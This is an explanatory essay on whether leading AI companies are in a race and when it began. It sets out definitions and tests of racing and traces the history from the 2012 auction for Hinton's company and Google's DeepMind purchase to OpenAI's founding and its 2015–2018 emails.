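# Is there an AI race between the large technology firms, and when did it begin?

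## What would make the competition a race

The "AI race" is a common name for the competition among a few American companies to build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence. Their main products are AI models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, images and computer code and can then write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Most people use them through chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The companies compete hardest over frontier models, those at or near the highest general ability reached at the time. Several also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, though each company defines it slightly differently. Building these systems requires researchers, who are scarce, and a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

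Journalists, investors and executives routinely call this competition a race. The word implies that a company can win and that none can stop without losing. If that is true, it matters for safety, because a company that believes it must hurry has a reason to test less. It could also be true of some years and companies but not others.

### The companies

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had large businesses before modern AI and can pay for AI with income from advertising, software, shopping or cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI started as AI developers. The names of models change quickly. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026.

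| Company | Main models, late 2026 | Main owners or backers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Microsoft | MAI; also sells OpenAI's models | Listed company |
| Amazon | Nova; also sells Anthropic's models | Listed company |
| Meta | Muse | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg controls most votes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 | OpenAI Foundation (a non-profit), Microsoft, SoftBank |
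| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Founders control 50.1% of general shareholder votes; Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares |
| xAI (also SpaceXAI) | Grok | SpaceX, Elon Musk's listed rocket company |

Some of these competitors own parts of others. Amazon was to hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after Anthropic's first public share sale in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Exact shares in OpenAI are harder to determine. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had about 13% after investing $64.6 billion, according to *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a report on SoftBank's accounts by the Chinese financial site 每经网. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) gives the OpenAI Foundation 26% and Microsoft 27%, the split from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Those two figures are probably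 too high by now. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 26% would have been worth about $220 billion, but Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the New York Times, credits the foundation with much less.

### Three kinds of competition

Two bakeries on the same street are in ordinary competition. Each watches the other's prices, and the one with worse bread sells less, but both can make a living for decades and their customers benefit.

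Two inventors working on the same device are in a technology race if only the first to file gets the patent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, defines such a race as a contest over a new technology in which the first company to develop it earns more than any other. Each firm values second place less than first, and third less than second. Taken literally, this definition is loose enough that it could cover bakeries on a street where the first to open earns the most. This section uses a stricter definition, in which whoever develops the technology first gets a disproportionate share of the reward.

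In an arms race, each side only wants to be ahead of the other, or at least not behind, and there need not be a finish line. A common comparison is a stadium where the front row stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and everyone ends up with the same view as before. The term comes from the study of states. Between 1897 and 1914, Britain and Germany each built more battleships in response to the other, and Lewis Fry Richardson later described this kind of action and reaction with equations.

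The term "arms race" only partly fits companies. Firms can respond to each other's spending as navies did. But a state arms for its security, may lose a war if it falls behind, and has no higher authority to enforce a rival's promise. A company that falls behind loses money, and at worst its shareholders lose their stake. Courts and regulators have authority over all the companies and could bind them with a single rule. Governments can end an arms race by treaty, as the naval powers did for a while at Washington after the First World War, whereas companies that agree on a joint limit may violate antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors.

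Companies also trade with their rivals, whereas no navy in 1910 rented battleships from the one it was building against. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms running into 2029, according to its share prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It has also agreed to pay at least $110 billion to Amazon, which is one of its shareholders.

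The rivalry between the United States and China may be a race between states. It becomes relevant to the companies when an executive or an official cites it as a reason to go faster. Even if that race is real, Google and OpenAI do not necessarily have to race each other, because a government afraid of China might just as well want them to pool their work.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these kinds of competition apart:

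1. Reaction to rivals: does a firm act because a rival acted?
2. Reward for being first: does being first bring a disproportionate reward?
3. Cost accepted to keep up: does the firm accept losses or risks that it would otherwise refuse?
4. Freedom to slow down alone: could it slow down by itself without losing its place?

Competing bakeries react to each other all the time, so reaction alone is weak evidence of a race. Competition becomes a technology race when firms react to each other and there is a large reward for being first. It looks more like an arms race when firms react to each other and their costs rise but their relative positions stay the same. If no firm can slow down alone, they face what economists call a collective action problem, in which all of them would be better off if all held back, yet each has reason to continue.

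One sign of a race is that firms react to their rivals. The best evidence is that a firm changed its plans after a rival's move, along with a document in which someone names the rival as the reason. It counts against a reaction if the firm's plan was already in place, or if a common cause, such as a new generation of chips, led all the firms to move at once.

Close release dates are weak evidence of a race by themselves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. TecAdmin wrote that OpenAI "answered", and the identical prices do look like matching. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. But a frontier model takes months to develop, so a rival's launch eight days earlier could have changed the release date or price but not much else. Anthropic also had its own reason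 for its date. According to the list of Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company opened its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors before a share sale, the next day.

A firm can also react to something its rivals never did. During the Cold War, the United States spent heavily because of a "missile gap" that existed mainly in American estimates. Similarly, Askell and colleagues note that companies can base their investment on what they expect rivals to invest, without knowing the actual amount.

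**Reward for being first.** The first company can gain patents or secrets that keep its product ahead, customers who find it a nuisance to switch, and first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues describe these advantages and those of coming later. They note that a follower can use the leader's research without paying for it, sees what customers want, and knows better what regulators will allow. Some economists think the latecomer's advantages are often larger. Lasting revenue from an early lead would be evidence that being first is rewarded, and followers who catch up quickly and prosper would be evidence against it.

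The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, but it does not seem to show a lasting advantage for the firm that gets ahead first. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the closed ones by only about four months on average. t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in one widely used ranking from Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of October, and that Anthropic regained it with Fable 5.2 in November.

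Yet the newest models earn most of the money. Anthropic took more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue from models less than six months old. On Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to different models, downloadable models handled more than half of the text in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. According to figures from the investment research firm Morningstar, cited by TechCentral.ie, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, so customers now pay very little for what the best model could do two years ago.

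This fits what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which firms compete to stay ahead with no endpoint. An endpoint would raise the stakes considerably. If AI systems could do most AI research themselves, the first company to get there might pull away from the rest. In 2019 Askell and colleagues called the case for a definitive endpoint speculative. By October 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, was telling investors that its business depended on automating AI research and would otherwise lose to rivals, if Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, reads its prospectus correctly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A company that believes in such an endpoint can behave as if it were racing even if the belief is wrong.

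One sign of a race would be a firm spending more, or taking more risk, than it would without rivals. Large losses are not enough to show this, because growing companies often choose to lose money for years. Good evidence would be a budget overrun that insiders attribute to competition, or a safety test that managers cut short to match a rival's release date. Spending that only follows demand from paying customers counts as evidence against a race.

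OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It was also on course to use up about $45 billion in cash over the year, compared with the roughly $25 billion it had planned in February, according to unnamed sources of the news site The Information, cited in the German investors' article *OpenAI verbrennt 45 Milliarden Dollar* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed the $45 billion figure. That account attributes the overrun to tougher competition, infrastructure, OpenAI's own chip and a planned consumer device, so the share due to competition is unknown.

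Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, and it owes the money however its business performs. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, the commitments equal a little over six years of sales. TechCentral.ie equates them to nearly 13 years of sales, but this overstates the risk because it uses the pace of early 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was slightly more than its revenue for the whole first half of the year.

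Risk is the more serious half of this test, since people outside the company may bear it. Askell and colleagues describe how a "race to the bottom" on safety would go. One company speeds up by spending less on safety, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut their own safety spending. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with more dangerous products. A price war has the same structure, except that the public gains from it. Drug makers also want to be first to market but mostly avoid this spiral. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which penalize drug makers for their failures, and they expected those pressures to be weaker on AI companies.

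One test of a race is whether a firm can slow down alone without losing its position. If a firm paused and kept its customers, that would be strong evidence against a race, while a lasting loss of position after a pause would be evidence for one. The size of the lead also matters, because a front-runner far ahead of the second company has less reason to trade safety for speed.

A firm's claim that it cannot slow down deserves little weight, because a firm that could but did not want to would say the same thing. In a passage quoted by TechCentral.ie, Anthropic told investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who accept no such limits. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Its conduct is consistent with that reading. External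 evaluators tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) presents the model both as Anthropic's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier" and as "the new leading model".

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders could not easily force it to hurry. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describe it as a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects alongside those of shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally picks the majority of the board. Whatever keeps Anthropic from slowing down comes from its rivals, its spending commitments, or its own belief that it should be at the front.

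In a coordinated slowdown, rivals would agree to develop more slowly, so no firm would have to go first. This would not have to end competition. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree to maintain an acceptable level of safety work and still compete on research.

### Why the starting date moves

Large companies began bidding against each other for AI researchers in 2012. Rivalry over AGI is easier to date from 2015, when OpenAI's founders set it up as a counterweight to Google. Competition for consumers grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Compute was already a motive when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, but competition for it reached its present scale only after ChatGPT.

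Two people can agree on every event and still disagree by a decade about when the race began, because they define a race differently. Someone who requires only that firms react to each other will choose an early year. Someone who also requires that firms take on burdens they would rather avoid, and be unable to stop alone, will choose a later one, or may doubt that the competition has become a race at all.

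### Emails, statements and spending

Most of the tests depend on the firms' motives. Internal emails are usually the most candid evidence of these, because people wrote them to colleagues at the time of the decision and not to impress the public. Lawsuits have made some of these emails public, including Musk's case against OpenAI and the American government's antitrust case against Google. But lawyers choose which emails to put before a court, and someone who warns the chief executive about a rival may really be asking for a bigger budget.

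Companies shape their public statements for an audience. A share prospectus is unusual because investors can sue over an omitted risk, so companies list nearly every risk they can think of. Readers can draw different conclusions from the same prospectus. Hindustan Times led with the warning in Anthropic's prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Mowshowitz thought the document played the danger down so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. Candour may also hurt a company. Anthropic warns in the filing that its stance on safety could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

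Spending is harder to fake than enthusiasm, but it doesn't show why a company spent the money, and even the amounts can mislead. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, nearly all of that was an accounting effect, because the company's rising value made the notes it had sold to investors more expensive on paper. He puts its cash flow over the same months at positive $3.9 billion. The reported loss is therefore a very poor measure of what Anthropic spent to compete.

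Executives have reasons to claim that they are in a race whether or not they are. Describing AI development as a race, known as race framing, helps them raise money, hurry employees and persuade officials that regulation would let someone else win. Critics add that such talk can itself make firms go faster. Executives have equally good reasons to deny that they are racing. If a company admits to it, regulators, customers and perhaps one day a jury may ask what steps it skipped. The same company may want to tell an antitrust judge that it faces fierce competition and a safety regulator that it never lets competitors set its schedule.

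## The first bidding for AI researchers and laboratories, 2012 to 2014

In October 2012 three people from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by an unusually wide margin. Two months later some of the world's largest companies were bidding to hire them.

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that academics had assembled. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million of the pictures. The programs then had to name the object in new pictures, choosing from 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. The best program was wrong 28% of the time in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 the program built by Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever cut this to about 15%, while the runner-up was at 26%.

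Their program was a neural network, a web of simple mathematical units whose connections adjust as it processes examples. The idea went back to the 1950s, but by 2000 most researchers had given up on it. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) reports that those who persisted often kept the words "neural network" out of the papers they submitted. Hinton's group made its network much larger than usual and trained it for less than a week on two graphics cards built for video games.

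The method behind the ImageNet result was worth money because it could also work on speech, text and advertising, and because it improved with more data and compute. Large internet companies had far more of both than any university. In 2012, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper on how neural networks had beaten older methods of speech recognition, so some of the eventual bidders already employed people who could tell what the ImageNet result meant.

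### The auction of Hinton's company

Metz's account, drawn largely from the participants, is the main source for what followed. Days after the Toronto paper came out, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese search company Baidu, urged his superiors to recruit Hinton. A Baidu vice president offered $12 million for a few years' work by Hinton and the two students. Hinton asked to look for other offers first, and Baidu agreed. He then founded DNNresearch, a company with no products and no plan to make any, because he and his students realized that large firms would pay much more to buy a business than to hire three academics.

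The four bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old start-up in London. Hinton ran the auction by email in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, during the field's annual conference there. He did not tell the bidders who they were bidding against. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million.

DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding, usually with a minute or two left before the deadline, until Hinton cut the time allowed for each bid to half an hour. Near midnight, with the price at $44 million, he paused the auction to get some sleep. The next day he ended it and sold to Google, because he cared more about where he would work than about getting a few million dollars more. The Google bidders thought he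 was joking. At least one company would therefore probably have paid more.

Google paid nearly $15 million each for the three people who knew best how to make the method work. It got no exclusive right to the method, which the Toronto group had already published. By the middle of 2013 Google had used a similar network to let people search their own photographs without labelling them first. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

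Metz calls the auction a "starting gun" and the beginning of a global arms race, and the publisher's description of his book *Genius Makers* uses similar language. He was writing in 2021, after the results were known. He describes Yu and a Microsoft researcher, Li Deng, flying to Beijing together after the conference, both aware that a new competition had begun, though neither said so. Yu's own view of the auction is better evidence. He believed that pushing the American companies to bid so high had shown Baidu's leaders how important deep learning (the new name for work on large neural networks) would be.

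The bidders were reacting to rivals, partly because they were learning from each other's bids. Nobody knew what three neural network researchers were worth in 2012. If another company with good engineers will pay $30 million, a bid of $31 million looks less foolish, even to a bidder that doesn't fear that company.

### New laboratories at Baidu and Facebook

Baidu announced an Institute of Deep Learning in January 2013, a few weeks after losing the auction. Facebook (now Meta), which had not bid, hired Yann LeCun of New York University in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory. LeCun had developed the type of neural network that Hinton's group used. He kept his university post, and the laboratory published most of its research. In May 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng to lead its research from an office in California. Ng, a Stanford professor, had helped start Google Brain, Google's neural network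 project.

These companies competed for the same researchers. But the researchers had enough bargaining power to insist on publishing, so each company's rivals soon had much of the research it paid for. It is odd that the companies accepted this if they thought they were racing to a finish line.

Large firms also bought start-ups. Hustad, in *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, counted DeepMind as Google's ninth "robotics-oriented" purchase in a little over a year, though DeepMind made no robots, which suggests how loosely people grouped these deals at the time. The research firm CB Insights counted more than 200 purchases of AI companies between 2012 and early 2017, with Google the most frequent buyer. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI company, and many were small teams that the buyer wanted mainly for their staff.

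### Google's purchase of DeepMind

DeepMind was unusual because its founders had said from the start that they wanted to build AGI. It had little to sell. According to sources of the news site Re/code, cited in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*, it had at least 50 employees and had raised more than $50 million, and its website mentioned games, e-commerce and simulations. Its best-known result was a program that learned to play several old Atari video games from the images on the screen.

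Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014), published in The Information, first reported Facebook's interest. A passage from that report, quoted in TheDomains' *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm Deep Mind* (2014), describes serious talks between Facebook and DeepMind in late 2013 but does not establish why they failed.

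Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, explains why he sold the company to Google rather than Facebook. According to a *Book review* of it on the forum LessWrong, Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it and failed. He had boasted about his investment to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped Google win. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* calls this a bidding war.

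Google did not disclose the price, and the reports differ:

- Re/code reported $400 million and described the deal as largely a purchase of talent, led by Page himself, in a passage that Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes.
- The news agency AFP, in *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), gave a range of $400 million to $500 million.
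- Efrati put it at more than $500 million.
- Later accounts, including Metz's book, give $650 million.

Even the lowest figure comes to up to $8 million per employee for a company with almost no revenue. But earlier that month Google had agreed to pay $3.2 billion for Nest, which made thermostats and smoke alarms. Two months later Facebook agreed to pay about $2 billion for Oculus, which made virtual reality headsets. The Oculus purchase suggests that Hassabis had judged Zuckerberg's priorities fairly well.

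Hassabis wanted a buyer that could pay for decades of research. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which follows Mallaby's account, describes the sale as giving DeepMind a rich parent company, something OpenAI and Anthropic still lack.

The founders also set conditions. Google agreed to create an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology, which Efrati called an unusual step, and the founders obtained a promise that their work would have no military use. These are early examples of safety terms in a commercial AI deal. Competition between the buyers probably helped the founders get them, because a start-up with several rich bidders can ask for more.

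The terms did not last well. The ethics board met only once, in 2015, according to a 2023 New York Times investigation. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. Google adopted a company-wide pledge against AI for weapons in 2018 and dropped it in February 2025. The founders had bargaining power until they sold DeepMind to Google, after which no outside body could enforce the conditions.

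### What the buyers thought they were buying

Few people at the large companies were aiming at AGI in these years. Metz writes that Hinton and Hassabis disagreed about whether it was a valid goal, although they worked for the same parent company from 2014. LeCun thought human-level AI was a long way off. Ng said in 2015 that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. So the best-known researchers at Google, Facebook and Baidu had mostly joined to make machines better at recognizing pictures, speech and text.

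Some people at the large firms were interested in human-level AI. Page had been saying since at least 2000 that the ultimate search engine would be an artificial intelligence, and in December 2012 Google hired Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicted human-level AI by 2029. In March 2014 Zuckerberg and Musk joined a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a small California company that wanted to build human-level intelligence, so Zuckerberg had at least some interest in the idea. But the investment in Vicarious was minor, and despite Page's ambitions, AGI was not the plan of Google as a whole.

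The companies hoped for more than better search, speech recognition and advertising. Google was working on driverless cars and, as Hustad's count shows, buying robotics firms. But driverless cars and robots were still ordinary products, which several companies could sell at once.

### How far this was a race

The companies were clearly reacting to each other at the auction, because they bid in response to one another's offers. The evidence that they kept doing so afterwards is weaker. The ImageNet result was public, and every large internet company could see in the same month that neural networks had become useful, so several of them would have opened laboratories even if none had cared what the others did.

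Satya Nadella, who became Microsoft's chief executive a few days after the DeepMind deal, testified in May 2026 that Google had been Microsoft's main AI competitor ever since it bought DeepMind, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. He was speaking more than 12 years after the deal, at the trial of Musk's case against OpenAI, to explain why he had not wanted a former Google executive on OpenAI's board. His testimony also fits poorly with a 2019 internal email, described in *Email Microsoft didn't want seen reveals rushed decision to invest in OpenAI*, in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, admitted that he had dismissed Google's early AI work as a "game-playing stunt". Scott would hardly have needed to admit this in 2019 if Microsoft had treated Google as its main AI competitor since 2014.

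The first companies to hire these researchers gained a real advantage, but it was brief. Very few researchers had Hinton's experience, and a company that hired one kept that person from its rivals. But the knowledge spread quickly. By 2014 nearly every serious ImageNet entry used a neural network, and in 2015 Microsoft won the contest, three years after it stopped bidding for Hinton at $22 million. The researchers could also leave, as Sutskever did.

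The costs were small for companies of this size. Hustad reports that Google had $56.5 billion to spend at the time of the DeepMind deal. The $44 million for Hinton's company was less than a tenth of 1% of that, and DeepMind cost roughly 1%. No company seems to have accepted a serious loss. The clearest sign of pressure came in 2015, when the organizers of the ImageNet research contest found that a Baidu team had tested its program on their server at least 200 times in under six months, using about 30 accounts. The rules allowed two tests a week. Repeated testing lets a team tune a program to the hidden answers, which makes it look better than it is. The scandal was small and posed no danger to the public, but someone had broken the rules to come first. The organizers barred Baidu for a year.

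Companies could also decline to take part. Microsoft dropped out of the auction and kept its customers, and Apple and Amazon do not appear among the bidders. Scott's worry in 2019 that Microsoft might not catch up suggests that moving slowly did hurt the company, but only later. Still, a company that can wait five years before worrying about its position is under much less pressure than one that fears a rival's next release.

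From 2012 to 2014, the rivalry between the companies as a whole looks more like ordinary competition for unusually scarce employees than a contest for control of AI. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), describes a "ferocious competition" for that control in Silicon Valley years before ChatGPT. That description fits Musk, Page and Hassabis, who were already arguing about who should control AGI.

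### The case for an earlier start

Google and Microsoft had been competing in search since the early 2000s, and search engines already relied on machine learning to rank pages and choose advertisements. In 2005 Microsoft sued Google for hiring Kai-Fu Lee, a speech-recognition scientist who had founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. In 2008 Microsoft offered $44.6 billion for Yahoo, mainly to catch up in search and advertising. That is about a thousand times what Google paid for Hinton's company, so if willingness to spend shows a race, the competition in search was a much stronger example than the bidding for Hinton's company.

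The reward for winning was also larger. In *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella takes the stand against Google*, Naishadham (2023) reports Nadella's testimony that Google had become dominant through unfair tactics, which had held back Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Even adding ChatGPT's technology in 2023 had not improved Bing's market share. However, Google was not the first search engine, so this was a reward for being the biggest.

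The argument for an earlier date is stronger for the rivalry between Google and Microsoft than for a contest over AI. Neither company was trying to build the most capable AI system, and either would have used another method if it had produced better search results. Google hired Lee to run its new office in China, and his knowledge of speech recognition was secondary. The companies of that decade also didn't always compete for staff. Google, Apple, Intel and several others secretly agreed not to approach each other's employees, until the American Justice Department forced them to stop in 2010. In 2012, Google was bidding for three academics and raising its offer every half hour.

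## The founding of OpenAI as an answer to Google, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders included Elon Musk; Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator; the software engineer Greg Brockman; and Ilya Sutskever, whom Google had hired through the 2012 auction. Unlike most researchers at the large companies, they wanted to build AGI from the start. They also feared that Google, which had owned DeepMind for almost two years, would build it first and control it alone.

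### The lawsuit behind the emails

Most of what outsiders know about the founders' reasoning comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in February 2018, accused them of turning a charity into a business for private gain. According to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

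On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The jurors found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

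Both sides chose emails that helped them. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection while it was the defendant, in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Its copies differ slightly from the court versions reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails. In one letter, "given the non-solicit agreement" has become "even the non-solicit agreement", and three replies sent over 19 hours all have the same timestamp. These errors change little, but the gaps in the record matter more, because the founders settled a good deal by phone and in person, and the emails contain almost nothing from inside Google or DeepMind.

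### Altman's argument for a second laboratory

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

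Altman left part of the argument unsaid. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever anyone else decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will have great influence over how people use it.
3. Google is likely to be first, and it should not have that influence.
4. People with better intentions should therefore build it before Google does.

The conclusion commits them to competing with Google, rather than only watching or criticizing it. To build AGI first, a new laboratory has to hire from the same small group of researchers, buy the same kind of computers, and work faster than the company whose progress it fears, so a plan to make AGI safer added a second organization trying to build it first.

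The weak point in this argument is the claim that AGI is coming anyway. Even if nobody can prevent it, another well-funded laboratory may bring it closer and leave less time for work on safety. The published emails do not show the founders weighing that risk in 2015. Altman did write in June that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. But he also suggested holding back a planned letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

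Musk also had a personal reason. He said in 2023 that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, once a close friend, did not take AI safety seriously enough. Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines, and Musk described the insult as the last straw. The New York Times placed this quarrel at a birthday party in July 2015, but Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013. If the Times is right, the insult came after Altman's first email and cannot have prompted the project.

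### The billion dollars and the pay rises

Musk thought the $100 million figure under discussion for the launch was too small. On 22 November 2015 he told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion the next month, but donors eventually gave the non-profit only a little over $130 million. International Business Times puts Musk's share at $38 million.

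On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. He had heard that its people were cornering recruits at the field's annual conference. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI then raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The reason for the raise is unusually clear, but Altman was repeating what he had heard, and no DeepMind document among the published emails confirms his account.

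Even so, OpenAI paid less than its rivals. In February 2016 Brockman tried to hire Ian Goodfellow, a prominent researcher whom Google paid $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year. OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 plus a bonus of $125,000. Goodfellow joined but had returned to Google by January 2018.

Musk was by then thinking about DeepMind constantly. DeepMind announced in late January 2016 that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player of the board game Go. Three weeks later, on 19 February, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating a "deep mind", apparently meaning human-level AI, might not pass 50% within two or three years but would likely pass 10%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. If every laboratory followed that advice, each would overestimate how fast its rivals were moving and try to outpace them,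 as happened with the missile gap.

Three days later Musk approved higher pay offers. Without the best people, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind", whose progress was causing him "extreme mental stress". He believed that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". These remarks are good evidence of why Musk was spending money but poor evidence of what Hassabis wanted, since Hassabis was a competitor whose company Musk had tried to buy.

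### Compute, China and control in 2017

In early 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers were useful but less important. By June 2017 OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and needed far more compute than it had expected. Sutskever now attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

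In July OpenAI's chief scientist estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI had been founded less than two years earlier to keep one organization from getting too far ahead, but he also wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras.

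On 13 July Brockman and Musk discussed whether a non-profit was still the right structure. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2018 and later to a government project. Fear of China may have strengthened the case for restructuring, but the founders were already considering it because they needed money for compute.

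They then fell out over who would control the new company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive, and initial control, though he wrote that his control would "change quickly" as the board grew. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him these terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his worry that Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", so they did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator either. In the same letter they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motive.

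Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

The letter revealed a problem with Altman's original plan. If no single person or company can be trusted with AGI, neither can the leader of a laboratory that builds it before Google does. A second laboratory reduces the danger only if it has better controls than Google, and in 2017 the founders could not agree on any.

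### Musk's view that OpenAI needed billions

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk wrote to the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy then argued that OpenAI could not raise money on Google's scale and might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Musk agreed, though he thought that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small.

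Musk had an interest in the plan, which would have put OpenAI inside a company he ran. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. On 26 December he wrote again to say that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

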